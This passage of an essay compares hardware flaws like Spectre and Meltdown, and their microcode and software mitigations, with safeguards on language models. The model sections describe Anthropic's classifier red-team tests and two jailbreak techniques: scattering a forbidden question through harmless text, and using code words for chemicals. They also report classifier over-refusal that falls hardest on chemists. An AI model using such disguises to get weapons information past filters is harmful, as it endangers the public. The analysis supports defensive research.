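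Reports disagreed on how far the redesign went. Cutress (2018), in *Intel at Hot Chips 2018*, wrote that Cascade Lake would solve variant 2 in hardware alone. Tom's Hardware's *Intel Unveils Cascade Lake, In-Silicon Spectre And Meltdown Mitigations* reported that variants 1 and 2 would still rely on the operating system. The April 2025 edition of Intel's table of affected processors supports Tom's Hardware, since it lists "Hardware + Software" as the remedy for variant 2. The Intel rows below come from that table, and the AMD row comes from iiab.live.

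| Processor | Meltdown | Spectre variant 2 | Spectre variant 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Skylake (server) | Software | Microcode and software | Software |
| Intel Whiskey Lake U (laptop) | Not affected | Microcode and software | Software |
| Intel Cascade Lake (server) | Not affected | Hardware and software | Software |
| Intel Sapphire Rapids (server) | Not affected | Hardware and software | Software |
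| AMD Zen 2 | Not affected | Hardware and software | Software |

On older chips, software fixes Meltdown by removing most of the kernel's memory from each program's address space. The newer Intel chips don't need this. The variant 2 column shows partial progress, but the hardware changes did not end problems with branch predictors. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* lists a microcode update for a later predictor flaw that affects Sapphire Rapids. The last column is the same in every row.

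Some new Intel chips still lacked a hardware fix for Meltdown. According to AnandTech's *Intel's New Core and Xeon W-3175X Processors*, the Core i9-9900K and two other new desktop chips had the fix because Intel made them from a new silicon design, but the refreshed Skylake-X processors did not because Intel reused the old silicon.

### Which of the two a model flaw resembles

Prompt injection resembles Meltdown if developers can stop a model from following hidden instructions without losing what people use the model for, and Spectre if they can't. Developers could test this by changing a model's training or design until known injections fail, then trying new attacks on it along with ordinary work, such as carrying out a checklist that a colleague has sent by email. If the new attacks fail and the model still completes the checklist, the flaw was like Meltdown, and a better model can remove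 it. If the model becomes safer only as it gets worse at such tasks, the flaw is more like Spectre. If the attacks still succeed, the result is inconclusive, because the developers may have tried the wrong repair. The same test applies to jailbreaks, except that the ordinary work should be legitimate requests that resemble forbidden ones. Jailbreaks seem like Meltdown because they get around a rule that the developer meant to enforce, but a request has no permission bit to show whether the model should answer it.

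## Microcode, firmware switches and other repairs above the silicon

Redesigned circuits couldn't help people who already owned an affected processor, so Intel, AMD and operating system developers changed the layers above the circuits, first to protect against Spectre and Meltdown and later against other faults. Companies that run language models do something similar when they change a model's prompt, filters or tools but not its weights.

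### How a microcode update works

A processor breaks each instruction in a program into smaller steps called microinstructions. *Reverse Engineering x86 Processor Microcode* (Koppe, Kollenda and colleagues, 2019) shows how AMD's K8 and K10 processors, released between 2003 and 2013, do this. Circuits translate common instructions, such as addition, directly into at most three microinstructions. For rarer or more complex instructions, the processor looks up a longer sequence of microinstructions in read-only memory each time.

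An update cannot rewrite a recipe in read-only memory, so it diverts the processor to a replacement:

1. At start-up, the firmware or the operating system places the update file in main memory and gives the processor its address.
2. The processor checks the file. The K8 and K10 only compute a checksum, which catches accidental damage. Intel has signed its updates cryptographically since 1995, and AMD has used strong protection since 2011, so that a chip can reject files from anyone else.
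3. The processor copies the new microinstructions into a small patch memory. It also fills its match registers, each of which holds one address in the read-only memory. The K8 and K10 have room for eight.
4. Whenever the processor reaches an address that is in a match register, it jumps to the patch memory. The patch can replace the rest of the recipe, or make an extra check and jump back.

*An Exploratory Analysis of Microcode as a Building Block for System Defenses* (2020) compares match registers to breakpoints, which programmers use to interrupt a program at a chosen line.

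Koppe and colleagues had no documentation, so they found the right addresses by trial and error. They loaded a patch that always crashed the machine, attached it to one address after another, and ran the same instruction each time. If the machine crashed, the instruction's recipe used that address. They could then write their own patches. To change the division instruction, for example, they diverted the processor at one step of the recipe and sent it back at the next. If they had sent it back to the same step, the match register would have diverted it again in an endless loop, so they had to find a step that the processor could skip without visibly changing the result.

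### What an update cannot reach

Koppe and colleagues could divert only instructions that have a microcode recipe. They knew of no way to intercept those that circuits translate directly, which include the most heavily used instructions. A patch of this kind could not correct an addition circuit that gave wrong answers.

Space for patches is also limited because the patch memory is much smaller than the read-only memory. A patch that adds checks can slow the processor down. The update mechanism can also be defective, as it was in AMD's K7 of 1999, the company's first processor to accept updates. Updates also cannot repair a circuit that has physically worn out.

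Spectre is also hard to fix with microcode. *SoK*, a survey of software defences against Spectre by Cauligi, Disselkoen and colleagues, says that chipmakers can efficiently deal with most related attacks, including Meltdown, through microcode or new hardware. The survey therefore concentrates on Spectre. It focuses on software defences because new chips take a long time to design and people are slow to replace old ones.

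### New controls for the branch predictor

Microcode did help with Spectre variant 2, in which an attacker's jumps influence the processor's guesses about another program's jumps. Intel's updates of early 2018 gave operating systems three new controls:

- Indirect Branch Restricted Speculation limits the influence of less privileged programs on jumps in the kernel.
- Indirect Branch Predictor Barrier stops earlier jumps from influencing later guesses. An operating system can use it when a core switches from one program to another.
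- Single Thread Indirect Branch Predictors keeps apart two programs that run on the same core at the same time.

The updates had no effect on variant 2 until the operating system used the controls, so each machine needed two changes from two suppliers.

The first updates also made some computers restart unexpectedly. Intel issued an advisory on 11 January 2018, according to Dark Reading's *Intel Says to Stop Applying Problematic Spectre, Meltdown Patch*. At first Intel named only two older chip families, Broadwell and Haswell. The following week it found similar behaviour on four more, including the newer Skylake and Kaby Lake, APH Networks' *Intel* reported. On 22 January, Intel told computer makers, cloud companies and owners to stop installing the updates, which Fortune (2018) said had taken months to develop. By then Intel had found the cause on Broadwell and Haswell and given its partners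 an early replacement to test, according to the statement reprinted in Firmware Security's *Intel* (2018).

Until the replacement arrived, owners had to choose between an unstable machine and one without the new controls. Intel knew exactly which behaviour it wanted to change but did not foresee how the change would affect the rest of the system.

### Repairs in software

Google's engineers developed another defence against variant 2, called the "retpoline", which needs no new microcode. It replaces each indirect jump in a program with a return, the instruction that normally takes the processor back to where it left off before running a function. The processor predicts returns from a separate record of recent function calls, which the attacker's jumps do not affect.

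1. The program makes a function call, so the record now lists a return address. The retpoline has a harmless endless loop at that address.
2. The program replaces the return address in memory with the real destination of the jump.
3. The program executes the return. The processor guesses from its record and speculates inside the loop, where it touches no secrets.
4. The real address arrives from memory. The processor discards the loop and goes to the right place.

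A retpoline avoids the predictor without repairing it, so developers have to rebuild every program they want to protect. The protection is also weaker on Skylake and some later Intel chips, which can fall back on the ordinary record of jumps when the record of calls runs out.

Linux's developers mitigated Meltdown with kernel page-table isolation. A page table is the map a processor uses to find the physical memory behind each address. Linux now keeps two maps for each program. While the program runs, the processor uses a map that leaves out all of the kernel except the code for switching maps, so a Meltdown attack has almost nothing to read. When the program needs the kernel, for instance to open a file, the processor switches to the full map, then switches back afterwards. The chip still acts on its permission check too late, so the flaw remains, but the mitigation works whatever program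 the attacker writes. It also slows down programs that call on the kernel often.

Variant 1 has no equally simple fix. Microsoft's compiler can search a program for code that looks vulnerable and insert barriers there. Cauligi and colleagues point out that the compiler relies on patterns that aren't backed by rigorous analysis, so it misses other code with the same weakness.

In their *SoK*, Hu, He and Lee sort the industry's fixes for speculative attacks by what they do: make the processor wait, clear its predictions, avoid predictions an attacker may have influenced, or restrict access to secrets. Most of these fixes require changes to existing software.

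### Switching a feature off

Some features are easier to disable than to repair. Intel's transactional memory, TSX, lets a program group several memory operations so that the program's other threads see either all of them or none. If another thread interferes, the processor abandons the group and undoes it. The fastest Meltdown experiments used TSX to suppress the exception that a forbidden read would otherwise cause.

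In November 2019, researchers disclosed an attack on TSX itself. Hu, He and Lee list it as "TSX Asynchronous Abort". When the processor abandons a group of operations, reads still in progress can pick up leftover data from the chip's internal buffers, including data from other programs. Later instructions can leak this data through the cache, as in Meltdown. For some of the affected chips, Intel supplied microcode with a new switch that lets the operating system disable TSX. In 2021, it released microcode that disabled TSX by default on a range of older processors.

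This was possible because Intel had never promised that a transaction would succeed. Programs that use TSX need another way to do the same work, usually ordinary locks, so they still run without TSX, but more slowly. Linux relied on the same kind of fallback when it hid AMD's faulty RDSEED instruction.

### An update that prevents damage but cannot undo it

In 2024, many owners of Intel's 13th and 14th generation Core desktop processors reported crashes. Intel said in July that a microcode error was making the processors request too much voltage. An update in August capped the requests at 1.55 volts. In September, Intel traced the instability to a clock circuit that ages faster at high voltage and temperature, and released a further update to prevent high voltages when the processor is under light load.

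The updates correct the microcode, so by the definitions used here they are patches. But Intel said that the updates would not restore processors that were already unstable, and those needed replacing. The same patch on the same model could therefore leave one owner with a working computer and another without one, depending on how long each processor had already run at the wrong voltage.

### EntrySign: a flaw in the update check

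Anyone who can load microcode can change what a processor's instructions do. Koppe and colleagues wrote malicious microcode for AMD chips that accept unsigned updates, and showed that an attacker could trigger it from a web page. Newer chips check the signature on an update, which is supposed to prevent such attacks.

In 2025, researchers at Google disclosed EntrySign, a weakness in that check. According to TechSpot, AMD had used a cryptographic function for a job it was not designed for, with an example key from a public document. This let the researchers pass off their own updates as AMD's. *EntrySign* (2026), guidance from the makers of Ubuntu Linux, lists processors from all five generations of AMD's Zen design as affected.

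An attacker first needs administrator rights on the machine. That may be why *CVE-2024-36347* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, gives the flaw a medium score of 6.4 out of 10. *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-7033, March 2025* (2025), from the server maker Supermicro, rates it high. An administrator can already read most of what is on an ordinary computer, but the flaw is much more serious for customers who rely on a feature AMD sells to protect their virtual machines from the administrators of the host computer.

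An operating system update cannot fully fix EntrySign, because the weak check takes place at a lower level. The owner needs new firmware from the computer's manufacturer. Without it, the processor remains vulnerable to forged updates. It also rejects AMD's newer updates, because it cannot verify their new signature format. On some older versions of Linux, trying to load a newer update can leave the processor with the outdated microcode stored in its firmware.

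Updated versions of Linux detect such a machine and load the last compatible microcode, from a release dated 27 October 2025. If the manufacturer never supplies new firmware, the machine stays at that version, and any later fault that needs a microcode patch will be permanent. Linux's developers also added their own check, so that the system loads only AMD updates whose digital fingerprints it recognises.

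### Repairs around a language model

The simplest repair outside a model's weights is a new line in the system prompt, which a developer can write in minutes. Unlike any of the hardware repairs above, the line makes bad behaviour less likely but doesn't rule it out. A label that marks a CV as data has the same limitation.

Dongol's "fence" restricts an agent's tools, and a closer counterpart to that is switching off TSX. However, a program without TSX can still finish its work by falling back on locks, while an agent that cannot send email has no other way to answer a customer.

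Tool restrictions also don't stop a model from writing out dangerous information, so companies rely on filters for that. Anthropic calls its filters Constitutional Classifiers and has published detailed tests of them.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic built the first system. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted kinds of content, such as high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then wrote questions and answers of both kinds. The researchers had these translated, paraphrased and disguised in the style of known jailbreaks, and used the results to train two classifiers. One checks the user's input, and the other checks the answer as the model produces it and can stop it partway through.

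### Testing the first classifiers

Sharma and colleagues focused mainly on universal jailbreaks, single methods that work on most questions in a dangerous field. They invited 405 people to look for one, offered up to $15,000 for each report, and gave them ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 participated actively and spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more. None of the methods in their 113 reports produced answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

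This prototype, however, also refused about 44 per cent of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat site, too much for a commercial product. Sharma and colleagues then trained a more practical version and tested it automatically on 10,000 generated jailbreak attempts. The model alone blocked 14 per cent of them, and the model with classifiers blocked over 95 per cent. Refusals on a sample of 5,000 real conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the system took 23.7 per cent more computing. The result from thousands of hours of human attacks comes from the prototype, not from this more practical version with its low refusal rate.

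In February 2025, Anthropic later let the public attack a deployable design for a week, using eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people took part, in more than 300,000 conversations. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two, and one of them had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic notes that the demonstration made attacks easier because an automatic grader told participants when they had succeeded and the company left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal use, it could investigate users who repeatedly set off the classifiers and train new classifiers.

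One apparent success against the prototype came from a mistake in the software around the classifiers. The output classifier correctly flagged the answer, but the software let up to 128 more tokens reach the user before the answer stopped. Meltdown also involved a correct check that took effect too late, but the prototype's mistake was in ordinary code, which developers can correct exactly.

### The 2026 successor

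Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found two ways around the older design. An attacker could scatter pieces of a forbidden question through a harmless text, such as a long computer program, and have the model put them together. Or the attacker could have the model use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemicals. The output classifier received only the answer, so it could not determine what the code words stood for.

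These disguises can also make the model worse at its task. In one test, Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74 per cent of a set of difficult science questions in plain form, but only 32 per cent under one disguise and 49 per cent under another. Cunningham and colleagues find this little reassurance, because the difference between the two disguises suggests that attackers could find one that lowers accuracy less.

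The new system judges each answer together with the question. It works in two stages:

- A "linear probe" examines every exchange. It is a very simple classifier that adds up the numbers the main model has already calculated while writing its answer, so it costs almost nothing to run.
- If the probe's score is high enough, a second classifier, a small language model, examines the exchange too. About 5.5 per cent of traffic gets this far. A weighted combination of the two scores then decides whether to block it.

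Cunningham and colleagues again paid people to attack the system, with eight target questions. They counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it got more than five of the questions answered in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, the attackers found one such vulnerability and no universal jailbreak.

| System | Result against attacks | Refusals | Added computing |
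|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, tested by people | No universal jailbreak in over 3,000 hours | About 44% of traffic | High |
| Practical version, tested automatically | Over 95% blocked, against 14% without classifiers | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | 23.7% |
| 2026 successor, tested by people | One high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts | 0.05% of traffic | About 1% |

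Cunningham and colleagues report that the newer design needs 3.5 per cent of the computing that the older one does. The 1 per cent figure is Anthropic's estimate for traffic to Claude Opus 4.

Refusals fell by less than Anthropic's comparison suggests. Anthropic reports an 87 per cent drop, from 0.38 per cent to 0.05. But when Cunningham and colleagues measured their own version of the older design on production traffic, it refused only 0.073 per cent, which makes the drop a little under a third. The average also hides differences between users. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did, and the 2025 system had a similar problem with chemistry, so a chemistry student will be wrongly refused far more often than someone who wants help with a cover letter.

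The evidence on security is encouraging but limited. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have exposed three or four high-risk vulnerabilities, so finding only one could be partly luck. The paid attackers did not find a universal jailbreak in an intermediate version either, but experts outside the programme found several using automated tools and considerable effort.

### Exact matches and learned guesses

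Microcode and a classifier differ mainly in how they decide when to act. A match register holds an address, and the microcode patch takes effect when the processor reaches it, so there is no threshold to choose and an attacker's phrasing is irrelevant. A classifier calculates how likely a text is to be harmful, and its developers choose the score at which it steps in. If they lower that threshold, the classifier catches more attacks but also refuses more harmless requests.

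A program can check exactly whether RDSEED returned zero, but not whether a paragraph about food flavourings would help someone make a weapon. A classifier learns from examples what harmful text tends to look like, and it can misjudge such a paragraph. These mistakes have little to do with randomness, because the classifier can give the same text the same wrong score every time.

An exact repair can still be a bad one, as Intel's withdrawn updates showed, and some hardware repairs are less precise than a match register. Microsoft's compiler is more like a classifier, since it detects patterns its developers know and misses equally dangerous code written differently. Its users could at least add barriers everywhere and accept a very slow program, but the equivalent for a classifier is to refuse every request.

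Classifiers can cover more than microcode can. Microcode cannot alter instructions that circuits handle directly, and it may run out of space. A classifier can examine every word that enters or leaves a hosted model, and Anthropic can extend it to a new subject by adding to the constitution and retraining the classifier.

But a classifier built from a language model may share the weakness it is meant to cover. AMD could fix its signature check by correcting a specific mistake, whereas a classifier can misclassify a disguised text even when its developers have made no mistake. Similar classifiers also tend to miss the same attacks, so adding a second one helps less than it might seem. Cunningham and colleagues found that two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other more than the probe's scores agreed with those of a separate classifier. In their tests on recorded jailbreak attempts,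 the probe combined with one small classifier stopped more attacks than two separate classifiers did, and cost less to run.

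## What mitigations cost and who may switch them off

A processor mitigation normally slows a program down without changing its output. The slowdown depends on how often the program triggers the mitigation's extra work, so the same mitigation can be unnoticeable on one machine and slow another considerably.

### A charge on every system call

A program must ask the kernel to read a file or send data over a network, and each request is a system call. Page-table isolation, the Linux mitigation for Meltdown, adds two memory-map switches to every call. Many Intel chips of that period also need a mitigation for microarchitectural data sampling (MDS), a group of attacks that read data left in the processor's internal buffers. The mitigation is to clear those buffers each time the kernel returns to the program.

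Behrens (2022), in *Understanding and Improving the Performance of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks*, timed these steps on eight processors. One was an Intel Broadwell server chip that runs at 2.4 billion cycles per second. On that chip, a single system call involves:

- 89 cycles for the two instructions that enter and leave the kernel, with or without mitigations
- 412 cycles for two changes of memory map, at 206 each
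- 610 cycles to clear the buffers

The mitigations therefore add 1,022 cycles to every call, however little the call does. Suppose two programs each keep one core fully busy, and one calls the kernel 20 times as often as the other:

| | Light caller | Heavy caller |
|---|---|---|
| System calls in one second of work | 10,000 | 200,000 |
| Cycles added | 10.2 million | 204.4 million |
| Extra running time | 0.4% | 8.5% |

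A program that does almost nothing except call the kernel slows down even more. If each call used to take 3,000 cycles in total, it now takes about a third longer.

Mitigations can also slow each indirect jump by a fixed amount. On the Broadwell chip, a retpoline adds 28 cycles to a jump that normally takes 16. On Intel's later Cascade Lake, it would add 49 cycles to a jump that takes 3. Linux doesn't use retpolines there, because the chip has a built-in restriction on speculation that the kernel can switch on once at start-up. Behrens measured no added delay per jump with that restriction on.

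### Page-table isolation in practice

In *KPTI/KAISER Meltdown Initial Performance Regressions* (2018), Gregg, at Netflix, compared performance with and without page-table isolation, using a test program that could make system calls at any chosen rate. He expected performance to fall by less than 0.5 per cent below 10,000 calls per second on each processor. The Register's *Meltdown's Linux patches alone add big load to CPUs* (2018) gave his estimate for 50,000 calls as about 2 per cent. A test of the MySQL database lost 5 per cent at 75,000 calls, and a stress test of another application lost 25 per cent at 210,000. The most extreme setting of the test program produced an overhead of more than 800 per cent.

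These losses are larger than the cycle counts alone can explain. At 75,000 calls per second, the map changes on Behrens's Broadwell chip would cause a loss of only about 1.3 per cent. The two machines differ, but changing maps also slows programs indirectly. The processor keeps recently used entries from its memory map in a small store called the translation lookaside buffer, or TLB. On older versions of Linux, each change of map emptied that store, and the program then had to wait while the processor looked the entries up again. Gregg traced the whole 25 per cent loss to these lookups, although his own formula had predicted a loss of less than 12 per cent.

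Owners could recover much of the loss while keeping the mitigation. On processors that supported it, Linux 4.14 could label each TLB entry with the map it belonged to, so entries survived a change of map. In a test with 5,000 calls per second and 100 megabytes of memory in active use, the labels cut the loss from about 2.1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Larger memory pages, which need fewer entries, turned the loss into a gain of 3 per cent. Gregg expected Netflix's systems to lose between 0.1 and 6 per cent at first and less than 2 per cent after tuning.

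Changing the program can also reduce the slowdown. MariaDB's *MyISAM and KPTI* reported that searches through whole tables could become much slower under page-table isolation when the database used its MyISAM storage engine. With the Aria engine and its default 128-megabyte cache, the largest test took about as long with isolation (6.30 seconds) as without it (6.34 seconds).

An average slowdown can overstate or understate the effect on any one machine. The Morning Paper's *An analysis of performance evolution of Linux's core operations* (2019) describes a study in which page-table isolation slowed tests of individual kernel operations by 22 per cent on average, and a test of receiving network data by 63 per cent. Datadog's *The Meltdown/Spectre Saga* reports that total processor use on computers run by the monitoring company's customers rose by less than one percentage point on average in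 January 2018. Most of those computers presumably spent much of their time on work that did not involve the kernel. An owner who wants to know how much a mitigation slows a particular machine has to measure it on that machine's own work.

### Newer processors

Behrens tested processors released between 2014 and 2021, five from Intel and three from AMD. The machines differed in speed, memory and number of cores, so he ran the same programs on each machine with mitigations on and off and compared the results.

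| Workload | What it mainly tests | Slowdown on older Intel chips | Slowdown on the newest chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEBench | Calls to the kernel | Over 30% | Under 3% |
| Octane 2 | JavaScript in the Firefox browser | Roughly 15–25% | Roughly 15–25% |
| Three PARSEC programs | Long calculations | Close to zero | Close to zero |

The large improvement on LEBench came mostly from newer chips no longer needing certain mitigations. Page-table isolation and buffer clearing caused most of the slowdown on Broadwell, and the newest Intel chips need neither. Some operations that are still needed also became faster. Clearing the branch predictor, which Linux does when it switches between programs, took 5,573 cycles on Broadwell and 836 on a 2021 server chip.

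JavaScript performance did not improve in the same way because its mitigations address flaws that the new chips still have. About half of the slowdown came from protections against Spectre variant 1. For example, before Firefox reads an entry in a list, an added instruction replaces the position with zero if it is past the end. The processor has to wait for the list's length before it can fetch the entry, which slows JavaScript by about 4 per cent overall. Similar checks on object types slow it by about 6 per cent.

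Much of the remainder came from Speculative Store Bypass Disable (SSBD), a defence against an attack called Speculative Store Bypass. In that attack, a processor guesses that a read does not depend on an earlier, unfinished write. If the guess is wrong, the processor may briefly use an old value, such as a password the program has just erased. SSBD turns this guessing off.

### The price of complete protection

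The kernel's defences against variant 1 had no measurable effect on LEBench, but Linux's developers add them by hand, only at the places in the kernel that they judge to be dangerous. Protecting everything adds far more overhead. *Beyond Over-Protection* (Marinaro, Buiras and colleagues, 2023) cites an overhead of around 440 per cent for a barrier at every load from memory or every branch. In their *SoK*, Hu, He and Lee say that software defences at least double running time and sometimes increase it eightfold.

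Engineers have since tried to hold back only the values that need protection. Speculative load hardening, a technique built into the LLVM compiler, tracks whether the processor has guessed wrongly and blanks out data when it has. Marinaro and colleagues put the expected slowdown at 10 to 50 per cent. They tested hardened programs on two ARM processor cores and found most of the added protection unnecessary, because the code did not leak on those cores without it. This result is specific to the cores tested, so a developer who removes the protection has to test again before running the program on different hardware.

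In *dfence*, Davoli, Grégoire and colleagues (2026) propose a new processor instruction that delays less work than an ordinary barrier, which makes all later instructions wait. `dfence x` holds back only the value in register `x` until the processor has resolved the guesses that value depends on, while unrelated work continues. A `dfence` between the two reads in a variant 1 attack would stop the secret from affecting the cache, because the processor would detect that the first read was invalid before releasing the value.

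Davoli and colleagues added the instruction to Proteus, an experimental processor, and tested it on cryptographic programs. It slowed them by less than 1 per cent on average. On the same kind of benchmark, speculative load hardening caused slowdowns of up to 9 per cent, and SSBD up to 56 per cent. The new instruction protects against both variant 1 and Speculative Store Bypass, whereas load hardening protects only against variant 1.

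The figure comes from favourable conditions, because programmers who write cryptographic code already mark which values are secret, and a checking tool uses those marks to confirm that each `dfence` is in the right place. Most software has no such marks. `dfence` also needs new hardware, so it cannot protect existing chips.

### Who sets the switches

Linux's developers set the defaults for most users, and those defaults do not give maximum protection. Behrens found that forcing SSBD on slowed one PARSEC program by as much as 34 per cent, while all the default mitigations together slowed it by well under 1 per cent. Because of this slowdown, and because the attack is difficult to carry out, Linux leaves SSBD off unless a program enables it. Until version 5.16, released in January 2022, Linux also switched SSBD on for programs that used a common sandboxing feature, which is why Firefox had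 it in the tests. The Firefox releases available when Behrens wrote did not enable it themselves.

Linux makes a similar compromise with MDS. Fully protecting a vulnerable chip requires turning off hyperthreading, the feature that lets two programs share a core at the same time. The developers left it on because they considered the loss of speed worse than the remaining risk.

The administrator of a machine can override these defaults with options that Linux reads at start-up. The option `nopti` turns off page-table isolation, and `nospectre_v2` turns off the defences against Spectre variant 2. Choosing individual options requires knowing what each attack does. Linux 6.17 added Attack Vector Controls, which let the administrator choose mitigations by type of attack. A computer that never runs virtual machines, for instance, doesn't need protection against a hostile one. According to UbuntuHandbook's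 *Ubuntu 25.10 Officially Released with Kernel 6.17 & GNOME 49* (2025), these controls make mitigations easier to manage.

A cloud company is in the opposite position, because it runs strangers' programs side by side. *Mitigating speculative execution attacks with ASI* (2022), a talk summary from the Linux Plumbers Conference, says that complete protection for such machines involves flushing several buffers very often and halting neighbouring cores, and calls the resulting slowdown "unacceptable in realistic scenarios". Behrens found only small slowdowns in virtual machines, but he tested Linux's default mitigations, which are less thorough. The speakers were also arguing for a new isolation feature, so they had reason to stress how much the alternatives slow machines down.

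### Intel and Canonical's decision on GPUs

In 2025, the chipmaker Intel and Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, agreed to remove a Spectre mitigation from Intel's Compute Runtime, software that lets programs use an Intel graphics processor (GPU) for general calculations. Fudzilla's *Canonical and Intel scrap GPU mitigations* (2025) reported in June that Canonical planned to build the software without its mitigations, with Intel's agreement, for an expected performance gain of up to 20 per cent. Ubuntu's package log, in an entry by Aaltonen (2025), in *[ubuntu/questing-proposed] intel-compute-runtime 25.27.34303.9-2 (Accepted)*, records the change on 15 August, and Ubuntu 25.10 followed in October.

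Security teams at Canonical and Intel concluded that the runtime's Spectre mitigations no longer improved security enough to justify the lost speed, according to the explanation quoted in Schneier on Security's *Ubuntu Disables Spectre/Meltdown Protections* (2025). The Linux kernel already contains defences against Spectre, and the runtime warns anyone who uses it with a modified kernel that lacks them. Intel's own published versions already left the mitigations out, according to Tom's Hardware's *Disabling Intel Graphics Security Mitigations boosts compute performance*. Canonical acknowledged that the change might open an unknown route for attack.

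The decision was narrower than the blog post's title implies. It left the processor's own mitigations in place. According to PC Gamer's *Security mitigations in Intel's GPUs rob up to 20% of their compute*, it affected only Linux programs that use the OpenCL or Level Zero interfaces, which games do not use.

Bruce Schneier agreed with the trade-off because Spectre attacks are hard to carry out and attackers have easier methods. The commenter Clive Robinson objected that this assumes future attacks will be equally hard. His objection has some force, since researchers kept finding new attacks for years after 2018, and a lack of known exploits is weak evidence of safety where nobody has looked for them. But it would also justify keeping every mitigation forever. *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War* (2023) argues that engineers should reconsider security trade-offs over time, which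 is a more workable rule. Ubuntu can restore the GPU mitigations in a later update if someone finds an attack that the kernel does not stop.

Another commenter said he kept mitigations on the laptop he used for browsing but turned them off on powerful computers that ran models and had no internet access. He reported differences of up to 30 per cent, though he did not name the programs.

### The cost of safeguards on a model

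That commenter could run the same job with and without mitigations and compare the times, because the correct result was the same either way. Some effects of a model's safeguards, such as the extra computing a filter uses, are just as easy to measure. But a safeguard can also change an answer or prevent one, and comparing run times doesn't measure the value of a missing answer.

The closest equivalent to a slowdown figure is the refusal rate of Cunningham and colleagues' classifiers, which refused 0.05 per cent of traffic, or one exchange in 2,000. That rate is low, but it is harder to interpret than a slowdown. Some of the refused requests may have been dangerous, so someone would have to read them to count the mistaken refusals. Those mistakes also vary in how much harm they do. One user may get an answer by rephrasing the question, while another gives up on a week's work. The figure also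 leaves out any refusals that result from the model's training.

Retraining can also make a model worse at ordinary tasks, as Musser and colleagues warned. A developer can check for this by giving the model the same test questions before and after retraining, but will find losses only in the subjects the questions cover.

Page-table isolation slows programs more if they make many system calls, and filters similarly hinder chemists more than most users, because chemists' harmless questions set off the classifiers more often. A programmer can often get the same result by rewriting the program to make fewer system calls or by switching to another database engine, but a chemist who avoids chemistry questions can no longer use the model for their work.

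Only the provider of a hosted model can lift its filters, as Anthropic did for approved users of Mythos 5. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave the filters out and retrain the weights to refuse less.

An administrator who turns off Spectre mitigations on a private computer mostly puts their own data at risk. The same is often true of someone who removes a defence against prompt injection from a personal assistant, so it is reasonable to let that person weigh speed or convenience against safety. However, a filter that blocks questions about weapons protects other people from the user. The person who most wants to switch it off may be an attacker, who would not see harm to others as a reason to keep it on.

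## Fixing one attack or the whole class: the variants after Spectre

Researchers have found new ways around the defences against Spectre every year since 2022. Most of these attacks are forms of variant 2, in which an attacker influences the processor's guess about where a program will jump next.

Engineers can respond to a new attack with an instance fix, which stops that one attack, or a class fix, which stops every attack with the same cause. One way to tell them apart is to describe the defence in a sentence. The description of an instance fix refers to a particular attack or a pattern that attacks have used so far, while that of a class fix states a property that the defence guarantees no attack can violate.

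Microsoft's compiler adds barriers where it detects vulnerable code, so the barriers are an instance fix. Page-table isolation is a class fix for Meltdown, because no program can read kernel memory that is missing from its page tables.

Many defences are harder to classify because their guarantee depends on an assumption nobody has checked. The retpoline, for example, turns jumps into returns, so it works only if an attacker cannot influence how the processor predicts returns.

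### The assumptions that failed

| Year | Attack | What the defenders assumed | What they missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Retbleed | Returns are safe from injected targets | Some processors also predict returns from the record of earlier jumps |
| 2022 | Branch History Injection | Separating the predictions of different privilege levels is enough | An ordinary program can still affect which of the kernel's own predictions the processor uses |
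| 2023 | Inception | The record of calls stays clean after the kernel starts running | The processor can add calls that do not exist |
| 2024 | Native Branch History Injection | The attacker must first put code into the kernel | The kernel already contains suitable code |
| 2024 | Cross-process Spectre | The predictor barrier clears every prediction | Faulty microcode left some return predictions in place |
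| 2025 | Training Solo | Training has to come from a different privilege level | The kernel's own jumps can mislead the predictor |
| 2025 | Branch Privilege Injection | The processor always stores a prediction under the right privilege level | The predictor updates late, after the privilege level may have changed |
| 2025 | VMScape | The predictor fully separates virtual machines from their host | The separation is incomplete |
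| 2026 | TONTOU | Nothing hostile happens between cleaning the predictor and using it | A timer can interrupt the kernel at that moment |
| 2026 | Branch Target Reuse | Deleted code leaves no prediction behind | A prediction can outlive the code and affect its replacement |

In *TONTOU*, Trujillo and Yan trace how most of these attacks and defences followed from one another. On Intel chips, Retbleed made the record of calls run out, so the processor fell back on the record of jumps. Linux's developers responded by tracking the depth of calls and refilling the record of calls when it ran out. On AMD chips, an attacker could plant an entry in the record of jumps at an address that the predictor confused with a return's address. AMD responded by sending all kernel returns through one central return and cleaning the predictor's entry for that location whenever the kernel started running.

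Inception defeated AMD's new defence. A processor predicts jumps and calls before it has decoded the instructions, so an attacker can make it predict a call that isn't in the code. The processor adds the false call's return address to its record before it detects the mistake. By triggering false calls while the kernel runs, an attacker can fill the record with an address of their choice after the cleaning has taken place. AMD then introduced Safe RET, a short sequence that makes a real call just before each return, so that the newest entry in the record is always harmless.

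On newer processors, Intel relied on hardware to keep the kernel's predictions separate from those of ordinary programs. Branch History Injection bypassed this separation by using the kernel's own predictions. The predictor uses the history of recent jumps to choose among its entries, and a program can shape that history just before it calls the kernel. The processor then picks a prediction that the kernel created for a different jump. Defenders at first thought the attack needed eBPF, which lets users load small programs into the kernel. After researchers carried out the attack without eBPF, Intel recommended clearing the history on entry to the kernel, and gave newer chips a hardware control, BHI_DIS_S, to isolate the history.

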